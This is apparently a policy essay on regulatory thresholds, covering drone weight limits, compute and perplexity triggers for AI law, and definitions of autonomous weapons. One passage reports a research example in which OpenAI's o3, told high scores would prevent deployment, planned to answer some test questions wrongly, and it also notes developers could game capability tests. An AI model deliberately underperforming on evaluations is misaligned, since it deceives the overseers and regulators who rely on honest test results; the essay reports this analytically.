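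The appeals court struck down the FAA's registration rule as it applied to model aircraft, and needed very little interpretation to do so. Kavanaugh (2017), in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, observed that the FAA had copied the statute's definition of a model aircraft into its own rule, so the rule regulated exactly what the statute barred the FAA from regulating. The FAA replied that the law had always required aircraft to register and that the rule only ended the agency's past leniency. The court disagreed because the rule created a new process, a new fee and new penalties for people who had never had to deal with the agency. It added that Congress was free to change the law.

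Congress restored registration within seven months, through a clause in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2018. Taylor also challenged Part 107, the FAA's general rules for small drones, and lost. Garland (2018), in *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, explained that section 336 protected only flights that met all five conditions. A hobbyist who failed any one had to follow Part 107, including its requirement that pilots be certified. Two people could fly the same drone over the same field for fun and come under different rules because only one followed a club's guidelines.

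In October 2018 Congress repealed section 336 and replaced it with a narrower exception for recreational flying, which requires a knowledge test and registration. Whether a drone must be registered still depends on both its purpose and its weight. A drone of 0.55 pounds or less needs no registration if its owner flies it only under the recreational exception, but a wedding photographer who uses the same drone for work has to register it.

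### Where 250 grams came from

The 0.55-pound limit is a conversion of 250 grams, the limit a task force recommended to the FAA in November 2015 after three days of meetings. Its 25 members were companies and associations, including drone makers, retailers and pilots' groups. They considered limits based on speed, altitude, cameras and the ability to fly autonomously, but chose weight because owners could easily understand and apply it.

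The UAS Registration Task Force's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) derives the number from the danger to a person on the ground. It starts with an estimate that an object carrying 80 joules of kinetic energy has a 30% chance of killing someone it hits on the head. That estimate came from a British study of debris from accidental explosions. Kinetic energy depends on mass and speed:

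E = ½mv²

To get from 80 joules to a mass, the task force therefore needed a speed. It assumed that the drone fails in mid-air and falls until air resistance balances its weight, after which it stops accelerating. At that point

mg = ½ρSCv²

where g is gravity (9.81 m/s²), ρ is the density of air (1.225 kg/m³), S is the area the drone presents to the air (10 by 20 centimetres, or 0.02 m²) and C is the drag coefficient, which the task force set at 0.3. With these values v² is about 2,669 times the mass in kilograms. Putting that into the energy formula gives

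80 = ½ × m × 2,669m, so m ≈ 0.245 kg and v ≈ 25.6 m/s.

The task force's answer was 250 grams at 25 metres per second, which works out at 78 joules. The rounding makes little difference, but the assumption about drag matters a good deal. With a drag coefficient of 0.6, the same method gives 346 grams. Without air resistance, a drone falling from 500 feet would hit the ground at 54.6 metres per second, and the limit would be 54 grams.

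The UAS Registration Task Force did not give figures for other weights, as Lawfare pointed out at the time, but the task force's assumptions are enough to calculate them for a drone of the same size and shape.

| Mass | Final falling speed | Energy on impact |
|---|---|---|
| 100 g | 16 m/s | 13 J |
| 199 g | 23 m/s | 53 J |
| 249 g | 26 m/s | 83 J |
| 500 g | 37 m/s | 334 J |

Doubling a drone's mass quadruples the energy of its impact, because a heavier drone also falls faster. For drones of the same shape, weight is therefore a fairly good guide to the risk of this one kind of injury.

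The task force then checked whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It assumed a city with 10,000 people per square mile (0.0039 per square metre), a fifth of them outdoors, and a drone that fails once every 100 flight hours. The chance of a death in each hour of flight is then

0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 100 ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁸

or about one death in 21 million hours. The task force compared this with an accepted risk of about 10⁻⁹ for airlines and an actual risk of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ for private and other general aviation, and found it reasonable.

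This second calculation supports the claim that a 250-gram drone is safe enough, but it doesn't justify a limit that low because it doesn't show that a 500-gram drone isn't safe enough too. Mass affects the result only through the 0.3 chance that a hit is fatal. Even if every hit were fatal, a drone of this size would cause only one death in about 6.4 million hours, about 1/320 of the rate for general aviation. A heavier drone would usually also be larger, and the formula probably underestimates hits because it ignores the width of the person, but neither problem changes this conclusion.

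Some members thought the limit would force people to register toys and make the scheme look silly, while others wanted no exemption for any drone. Some noted that other countries had set or were considering limits of one or two kilograms. Groups representing crewed aviation were unhappy that nobody had good data on what a small drone does to an aircraft engine. The calculation left out mid-air collisions because of this lack of data.

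All members agreed that the 0.55-pound threshold was for registration only, and they asked the FAA not to base other restrictions or categories on it unless safety required that. In 2021 the FAA used 0.55 pounds again, as the weight limit for the lightest category of drones that may fly over people, but it added a separate condition about exposed rotating parts that could cut skin. Still, drafters can reuse a number from another rule, just as they can reuse a definition, and they may not know that this one was based on a drag coefficient.

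### Drones that weigh 249 grams

In October 2019 the Chinese drone maker DJI launched the Mavic Mini, which weighed 249 grams, had a stabilised camera and could fly for up to 30 minutes. DJI advertised the weight and told customers that it put the drone in the lightest class, which many countries exempt from some of their rules. This is direct evidence that DJI used the exemption to sell the drone.

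Japan's aviation law at the time applied to drones from 200 grams, and DJI sold a 199-gram version there with a smaller battery that flew for only 18 minutes. DJI very likely designed it to stay under the legal limit, since few customers would otherwise accept 12 minutes less flight time to save 50 grams.

There is only weak evidence that DJI, which was also a member of the 2015 task force, helped to set a limit that suited its products. The report doesn't record how individual members voted, and DJI released the Mavic Mini four years later. At the time it sold mostly heavier drones, so it would have gained more from a limit of one or two kilograms.

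Whether DJI was gaming the rules depends on which risk they are meant to reduce. On the task force's assumptions, the 199-gram version hits the ground with about a third less energy than the 249-gram one, so if the law is meant to prevent head injuries, DJI did what a regulator would want. But the lighter drone can film through a bedroom window or fly into an airport's approach path just as easily. Registration was supposed to connect a drone to its owner after an incident, and DJI avoided it without making these incidents less likely.

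Japan lowered its limit from 200 grams to 100 grams on 20 June 2022. On 1 January 2026, Britain lowered the weight at which anyone flying a drone must take a theory test from 250 grams to 100. Owners of drones between 100 and 250 grams must also register as operators if the drone has a camera. The timing is consistent with regulators responding to capable drones just below the old limits, but dates alone can't show that DJI's models caused either change, because small drones were improving generally. The risk of injury from a falling drone doesn't explain the new limit well, since 100 grams corresponds to only 13 joules in the task force's model. Britain's camera condition suggests that privacy had become at least as important as injury.

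A manufacturer could now do the same at 99 grams, though a drone that light would have less battery to remove. An owner can also push a 249-gram drone over a 250-gram limit by clipping on propeller guards weighing two grams, because the task force counted everything the drone carries.

Companies can design products to stay just within any numerical limit, whether it is a weight, the message rate that defines high-frequency trading or the amount of computation used to train an AI model. Designing to the drone weight limit usually made the product less dangerous in at least one respect. A limit for AI agents may not work as well. If a law covered only agents that can spend more than €500 in one payment, a provider could set the maximum at €499 and let the agent make a thousand payments. A limit on total daily spending would be much harder to avoid this way.

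### When the pilot cannot intervene

The 2012 US statute defined an unmanned aircraft as one that operates "without the possibility of direct human intervention from within or on the aircraft". The definition depends on whether someone on board can intervene, not on how independent the machine is. A toy that a child steers with a joystick is therefore unmanned, and so is a delivery drone that picks its own route. An air taxi with an emergency landing button might not be, because its passenger can intervene.

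The EU's main regulation on flying drones, Regulation 2019/947, defines an "autonomous operation" as one in which the aircraft operates "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". A drone following a programmed route is therefore automatic, not autonomous, if a pilot could take over. Under guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, losing the radio link or carrying out an emergency procedure does not make a flight autonomous. Otherwise, an equipment failure could change a flight's legal category partway through. The agency does not allow autonomous operations in the "open" category, where people can fly without prior authorisation.

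The test is based on what the pilot could do, so nobody has to measure how much the pilot actually did. That makes it more workable than wording such as "limited human intervention", but it is also easy to satisfy on paper. Suppose one employee watches 40 delivery drones on a screen, with a stop button for each. The employee can intervene in any one flight, but probably not in three at once, and perhaps not in the two seconds before a drone hits a crane. A regulator could therefore require the operator to show that a person can notice a problem and correct it in time.

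Under the same test, a coding agent with approvals switched off would be non-autonomous while its user sits at the screen and can stop it. That differs from California's July draft, which focused on whether the system waits for consent. If the user starts a long task and goes to bed, the agent's status is unclear, because the stop key still works but nobody is there to press it.

The FAA has taken another approach in Part 108, its proposed rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's line of sight. Under Part 107, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains, a pilot or a chain of observers must keep the drone in view unless the FAA grants an individual waiver. Part 108 would make flights beyond line of sight routine. The FAA published the proposal on August 7, 2025, and a 2024 statute gave it 16 months from then to issue a final rule. On December 3, four days before the deadline, Ryan (2026)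 reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule had been under White House review since July 10, so its details may change.

FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two positions that would replace the pilot in the usual sense under the proposal. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training and compliance with the rules. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the duty to comply would rest on the operating company, whereas under Part 107 it falls on the individual who flies.

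This solves a problem that definitions based on autonomy tend to create. If a law holds whoever is steering responsible, a company can reduce its responsibility by letting the software steer. Under Part 108, the company would have the same responsibility whether a coordinator gave the drone twenty commands or none. It would also have to record the flight path and the staff assigned to each flight, so investigators would know whom to ask. A law on AI agents could similarly require every deployer to name a person responsible for each agent, without first deciding how autonomous the agent is.

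Drone operators, including industry groups and companies, objected that the proposal goes too far in removing the pilot. They read it as ruling out manual control, because coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system (DLA Piper, 2025). They argued that this would remove a safety backstop and stop existing businesses that depend on skilled pilots from operating. The objection is serious because a coordinator who can tell a drone to land, but can't steer it around a child in the landing area, has a limited ability to intervene. The FAA's proposal partly addresses this through requirements for the drones themselves. Manufacturers would have to test them against industry standards, and the drones would have to detect and avoid other aircraft that broadcast their position.

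Aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to Part 108 drones in some circumstances, but not when taking off from or landing at an airport. The pilot of an old plane without a transmitter would have to avoid a small drone that may be very hard to see. Ryan reports that the FAA reopened comments on this provision in January 2026, and that the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's plans for how crewed and uncrewed aircraft will communicate and avoid each other.

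The proposal also contains a new threshold. Operators with small fleets and lighter drones could fly under a permit, which the FAA could issue quickly. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate, a formal safety management system and closer supervision. A company near the fleet limit might try to split its drones between two subsidiaries, so the FAA will need to specify in the final rule when it counts related companies together.

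## Defining AI agents by what they can do

No instrument measures what an AI agent can do, so a drafter who wants to regulate dangerous abilities has to pick something that stands in for them. A law can list an ability, such as running code, or set a score on a test. It can also use a proxy that tends to rise with ability and is easier to count, such as the computation used to train a model or its developer's annual revenue.

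### Checking an ability, a score or a proxy

A listed ability is the easiest criterion to check. To apply the sample clause on systems that can send money, alter a stored record or run code, the customer's own IT staff could look at the agent's tools and ask it to pay someone one cent. A regulator could do the same on a visit. The clause also sorts the six test systems fairly well, since it leaves out both chatbots and treats the coding agent the same whether approvals are on or off.

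The word "can" is hard to interpret, as "capable" was in California's SB 1106. An agent with a command line can write its own program to call a bank's payment service, so whether it can send money may depend on whether someone left a password in a file. A broad reading would count nearly every agent with a command line as able to send money. A narrow reading would count only agents with a payment tool, so a company could avoid the definition by removing the tool, even if it left the password in the file.

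A test score is a closer measure of danger because it reflects how well an agent does something. Many large developers already use scores voluntarily. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares 12 companies' safety policies. Most of these policies describe dangerous levels of capability to be compared with evaluation results. The developer usually chooses the level, runs the test and interprets the result. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asks Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory regulation based on capability. To be credible, such regulation would need testers who don't work for the developer and who can use the model before its release.

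Those testers would also have to choose a scaffold, because the score depends on both the model and the scaffold. A model that fails a hacking exercise in one attempt without tools may pass it with a command line and fifty attempts. Osmond and Jego argue that testing built for fixed outputs can't validate a system that makes up its own steps. That is true of a quiz, but testers can also give an agent a whole task and check the result. A bigger problem is that testers don't have the customer's tools, passwords and data.

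Training compute is the most popular proxy. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines it as the total number of operations a computer needs to perform to train a model. Engineers often estimate it with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments it trains on. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, N counts only those. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer chooses both numbers in advance, so it can work out its legal position before training starts.

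*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) defends compute thresholds by arguing that compute corresponds to performance, "with occasional surprising leaps", and so lets a law target a chosen level of risk. But outsiders can't easily check how much compute a developer used. A cloud company knows how many chips it rented out, but not necessarily what the customer did with them, and developers usually keep the total secret. A regulator would mostly have to accept the developer's records or send in an auditor.

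Revenue is much easier to verify because accountants already check it, but it is the trigger least connected to what an agent can do.

### Compute and revenue limits in current law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic arithmetic steps. The provider must notify the European Commission, but can argue that its model doesn't pose that risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. The EU can therefore correct the classification in either direction when the amount of training computation is a misleading measure of risk.

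California's SB 53 sets the limit at 10²⁶, ten times higher, and gives regulators no comparable power to designate smaller models. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two figures. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state to enact a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models.

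A bipartisan group in the U.S. House presented a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would require "large frontier developers", again those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish risk frameworks and reports. Each developer would have to hire a licensed outside verifier, with access to company materials, to check whether it follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate. The draft would also override some state laws, a provision that drew much of the criticism.

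Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that rules apply only above 10²⁵ FLOPs, and only to companies with either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. The spending test covers rich laboratories that a revenue test would miss because they have not sold anything yet.

Four imaginary companies show how much the choice matters.

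| Company | EU presumption | California, any duties | California, heavier duties | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: trains with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, earns $2 billion from AI | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| B: trains with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, earns nothing, spends $1.5 billion on AI research | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| C: trains with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, earns $50 million, spends $300 million | Yes | Yes | No | No |
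| D: trains nothing, earns $2 billion, gives tools to a model it downloaded | No | No | No | No |

Company C has the model with the most compute, but it avoids two of the four triggers because it is a small company. Exempting small companies may be a fair way to protect start-ups, but it has little to do with danger. Company D is the only company that certainly runs an agent, and it avoids all four triggers.

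### When the scaffold supplies the ability

A compute limit applies to the model, so a chatbot without tools and a coding agent that deletes databases fall on the same side of the limit if both run on the same model. If that model took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train, both are under the limit. Adding the agent's tools and permissions requires no training, so it doesn't increase the total.

There is still a decent argument for regulating the model. Thousands of companies will build scaffolds, which can take only an afternoon, but few can train a leading model. Duties on those few could make every agent built on their models somewhat safer. However, such duties mainly address dangers that a developer can find by testing the model, and they help less when the danger comes from the access an agent is given, such as when a modest model has an administrator's password.

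European rules on modified models don't close this gap. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company that runs the model in a loop and connects it to a bank account uses no training compute, so it would not normally become the provider.

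Osmond and Jego describe a company that downloads an open-weight model (one that anyone can run on their own machines), runs it in a loop and gives it access to a live database. They argue that the AI Act's division between provider and deployer breaks down because the deployer has changed what the system can do. Their claim is too strong if the company builds the agent for a use on the Act's high-risk list, since the company can then take on a provider's duties. The claim is much more accurate for an agent that pays invoices, a use that isn't on the list.

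Companies may still be able to avoid a law that names a specific ability if no single company supplies the whole system. Suppose the law puts duties on whoever "supplies an AI system that can send money". One company publishes the model, a second sells a scaffold that works with any model, and a haulage firm connects the two to its bank. The model company can truthfully say that its product only returns text. The scaffold company sold a program with no model or payment tool in it. The haulage firm put the pieces together, but it can say that it only used what it bought and supplied nothing to anyone.

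Each of them has a reasonable argument, but the agent can still empty the account. The law could put the duty on whoever supplies the last thing the agent needs to be able to do this, but that is again the customer.

### Ways to stay under a limit

The simplest way to avoid a compute limit is to stop training just before reaching it. The developer of the 100-billion-parameter model could train it on 16 trillion tokens, using 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and staying under the EU's limit. Training on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOPs and exceed the limit. The two models would probably be almost impossible to tell apart in use.

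Some capable models fall below the American line. In 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, in a message quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that the same was true of most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art. McCandlish clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

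The fact that most of this year's Claude models were trained with less compute than the 10²⁶ limit isn't evidence that Anthropic was trying to avoid regulation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Anthropic has also recommended a limit of 10²⁵ since June, even though it expects that to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. A company trying to stay under a limit would be unlikely to ask lawmakers to lower it. McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ limit alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. If so, the limit failed to cover the best-known agent accident of the year even though no one had deliberately evaded it.

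Another route is distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains some of the large one's skill for a fraction of the compute. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned small open models on text from its reasoning model R1, which greatly improved their mathematics. This shows that the route is practical, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek was trying to escape a law, since it published the method and the models openly.

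The AI Act partly accounts for distillation. One of its recitals counts the compute that a developer uses to generate synthetic training text, but it doesn't mention the compute used to train the large model that generates the text. The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly extended to models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

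A developer can also use less computation in training and more when the model runs, by letting it write out longer reasoning or make many attempts. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses OpenAI's charts for its 2024 model o1, on which scores in a mathematics competition rise with both kinds of compute. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, each gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last. That makes this approach expensive for everyday use, but not for a company that needs one difficult job done. None of the training limits above counts the computation used when a model runs, and OpenAI and its competitors have sold reasoning models throughout 2025 and 2026.

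If a law defines agents by a list of abilities, the obvious way to evade it is to ship a product with a listed ability switched off. A company might sell an agent without a payment tool but let customers add one from a menu. Codex and many other agents already let users connect outside tools. This is ordinary product design and a sensible security measure, so it would be hard to challenge in court. A regulator would have to prove that the company left the tool out to avoid the law.

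Defining AI agents by a test score gives developers a reason to make their models score low. A developer could give the testers a weak scaffold, allow one attempt instead of fifty, or train the model to refuse the kind of question on the test. The model may also underperform without being told to. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research published an example in which OpenAI's o3 was given text saying that a model would not be deployed if it scored too high on a chemistry test. Its written reasoning then included a plan to get some of the answers wrong. The researchers had designed the situation to test for this behaviour, so the example doesn't show how common it is. But a law with a maximum score would create much the same situation for every model that had information about the law.

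### How long a threshold lasts

Some developers and commentators describe agents by the length of task they can handle, and a law could use that as a trigger. METR measures it by how long the task would take a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length at which it succeeds about half the time. If the horizon is now T and doubles every d months, it will be T × 2^(t/d) after t months. It therefore reaches a threshold X after

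t = d × log₂(X/T) months.

An Anthropic text that 53AI reposted gives METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, as "at least" 16 hours. METR's original 2025 study found a doubling time, d, of about seven months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that METR's trend accelerated by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time from seven months to five. The last column shows a faster case, with a doubling time of three months.

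| Threshold X | Doublings needed from 16 hours | d = 7 months | d = 5 months | d = 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 9 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 24 months | 17 months | 10 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 49 months | 35 months | 21 months |

These times are counted from the date of METR's measurement, so part of each has already passed. They are also upper limits for each value of d, because the true horizon may have been longer than 16 hours. If it was 32 hours, every figure falls by one doubling time.

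Legislation is slow by comparison. The EU adopted its high-risk rules in 2024 and will first apply them in December 2027, about 40 months after the AI Act entered into force. At one doubling every five months, that is eight doublings. Starting from 16 hours, a legislature that wanted no agent to have crossed its threshold before the rules applied would have to set it at 16 × 2⁸, or 4,096 hours. That is about two years of someone's work, and the rules would cover no agent until one reached it.

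Nobody could check such a threshold today. METR described 16 hours as near the upper end of what it can measure without new tasks, so even the working-week limit is beyond its current tests. It is also somewhat unclear what those tests measure. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a 2025 forum post, points out that METR's long tasks also tend to need more specialist knowledge than the short ones. An agent might therefore fail an eight-hour programming task because it is difficult, yet still manage eight hours of routine invoice processing, which is the more relevant test for a law aimed at unsupervised office work.

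As agents improve, more of them pass a task-length threshold, and the law eventually covers harmless ones too. Compute limits can have the opposite problem. Epoch AI explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute, so dangerous models gradually fall below the limit. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOPs today would take 10²⁵ in about 25 months. Anthropic began to recommend a threshold of 10²⁵ less than a year after California enacted one of 10²⁶.

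backslashN worries that this also undermines plans for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing centres, since smaller unmonitored ones may soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov replies in the same discussion that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guesses that this year's improvements cut the compute for a given level by about a factor of three, and that matching Anthropic's strongest recent models would still take around 10²⁶ FLOPs. On that estimate the American limit still covers the most capable models, but perhaps not for much longer.

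### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a different proxy, based on what a model has learned instead of how much computation its training took. They intend it as a limit on development, but a legislature could easily use it to define an agent.

The measure is perplexity. If a language model gave the tokens that actually come next in a text probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of their negative logarithms:

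L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the scores for next-token prediction that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released on November 22. Lower scores mean better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, where that probability would be about 50%.

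Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" and cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The full passage, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), bases the limits on perplexity "and other measurements". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea on November 30. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

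One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it stays the same if a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who preferred perplexity to compute for roughly this reason.

However, loss per token is hard to compare between companies because each company cuts text into tokens in its own way. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 1,000 for each. If one company's system cuts the passage into 1,250 tokens, its model's loss is 0.80. If the other's cuts it into 1,500, its model's loss is 0.67, which appears to put it past Pachocki's window. A company that wanted to stay above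 a limit could use longer tokens. Dividing by the number of letters instead of tokens would fix this problem, but the choice of test text would still matter.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit (summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究*, 2026). Loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Developers can change the measured loss by arranging training or formatting the test differently. A limit on loss would also encourage them to use more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

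Kaplan supports the first point with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal index of general capability, which combines results from many tests.

| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss but very different abilities. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with scores of 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) concludes that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the scores come from different test set-ups, so they aren't perfectly comparable. However, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is hard to explain that way.

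Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved enormously by GPT-6.2. A law triggered by perplexity would have missed almost all of the progress that turned chatbots into working agents, and then might have covered every new model within a few months.

Kaplan is right that loss can't be the only measure, but Pachocki hadn't proposed that it should be. Kaplan argues that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. A very low loss is therefore a good reason to impose a duty, but a high loss is a poor reason to grant an exemption, and o3 would have qualified for one on that basis.

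Kaplan proposes replacing a single limit with an index of finished models' capabilities, tests of whether the models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the laboratories to verify the results. These measures are closer to what people fear from agents than perplexity is, and the auditors would fill a gap that Altman and Brockman left. But a developer could lower a model's score on the index by testing it with a weak scaffold or too few attempts, so the auditors would need to control how the tests are run as well as read the results.

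## Autonomous weapons: defining by the absence of human intervention

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on which weapons are autonomous. Most official definitions depend on whether a person intervenes between switching a weapon on and the attack, so applying them doesn't require a test score or an estimate of training compute. But the definitions differ on what counts as intervention and how independent a weapon must be. As a result, one covers naval guns that entered service in 1980, while another covers almost no weapons that armies own.

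### Four official definitions

In Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition of these weapons to the directive's 2012 version. The word "further" matters because a person always intervenes at least once, by switching the weapon on. The definition doesn't mention artificial intelligence, so a weapon that uses only a radar and a fixed rule about what to shoot can qualify.

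The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses almost the same test, which is whether the weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, traces this wording to 2015, when the ICRC defined "select" to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target.

Britain's military doctrine of 2017 defined autonomy much more narrowly. An autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing its own way to bring about what its commander wanted. A machine that followed preset rules was only "automated", even if no one supervised it. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition differed from those of most other governments. Machines are now closer to meeting the British definition than they were in 2017, since a drone controlled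 by a current language model could arguably interpret an order such as "keep this road clear until dawn".

China set the highest bar, in a working paper for the Geneva talks in 2018. It listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

1. it is lethal;
2. no human intervenes or has control at any point in its task;
3. nobody can stop it once it has started;
4. it kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets;
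5. it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

A weapon has to meet all five criteria on China's list, so an off switch is enough to take it outside the definition. Few armed forces would want a weapon that meets them all. The law of war already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, so a ban limited to weapons that fit the list would add very little.

### A naval gun, a missile battery, a loitering munition and a landmine

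| Weapon | US directive | Red Cross | Britain, 2017 | China, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a ship's close-in defence gun | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Patriot missile-defence battery in automatic mode | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Harpy loitering munition | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Landmine triggered by pressure | Excluded by name | Disputed | No | No, but it arguably meets four of the five criteria |

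The Phalanx, developed by the US Navy, is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles about to hit a ship. Sari notes that it searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement, and that more than twenty other countries have adopted it. Britain, which has it on its warships, argued in 2018 that the Phalanx detects targets using parameters set by its controller but can't both detect and select them by its own reasoning.

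The Patriot's crew can let the battery launch missiles automatically or require an operator to approve each launch. If the operator really decides on each launch, the battery isn't acting as an autonomous weapon under either the American or the Red Cross test. The hardware and software are the same in both modes, so the battery resembles the coding agent that can run with approvals on or off.

The Harpy flies to an area its operators have chosen, searches for radar signals, compares them with a library of enemy radar signals and dives into a radar whose signal matches. Its operators choose the kind of target but not the particular radar. The American and Red Cross definitions cover the Harpy, but Britain's doesn't, because matching a signal to a library doesn't require understanding a commander's intent.

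The landmine, one of the oldest automatic weapons in use, comes closest to meeting China's definition, even though that definition seems to describe a future weapon. An old mine with no self-destruct mechanism is lethal, works without human control, can't be switched off and explodes under a soldier or a child. It fails China's test only because it doesn't learn. Sari argues that a mine only reacts to whatever touches it and doesn't choose between targets, but the ICRC has described mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

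### What an operator must do under the American exclusions

Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to approve most of them before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain defensive weapons with a supervising operator don't need this approval.

A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". The operator must select the targets, but the weapon may find and track possible targets, show them to the operator, prioritize those selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target.

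A homing missile that locks on to its target after launch can also qualify as semi-autonomous if the operator follows procedures that maximize the chance that its sensor will detect only the chosen target. If the operator fires it at a particular warship with no other ship nearby, it is semi-autonomous. Sari would treat the same missile as much closer to an autonomous weapon if the operator fired it into a wide area to hit any enemy warship it found. The classification therefore depends on how the operator uses the missile as well as on how it works.

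Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review only if it has no mode in which it is designed to work autonomously, so a manufacturer can't avoid the review by delivering a weapon with its autonomous mode switched off. California's July draft on agentic AI had no such clause, so it was unclear whether the draft covered a coding agent that can act without approval but is set to ask for it.

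Defensive weapons such as the Phalanx are still autonomous weapons under the directive, but they are exempt from the senior review if they meet several conditions. An operator must be able to stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage, though the operator doesn't have to approve each shot. The weapon may select only objects as targets, not people. It must also be defending a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle against attacks that come too fast, or in numbers too large, for people to handle. The 2023 revision extended the exemption to the defence of drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

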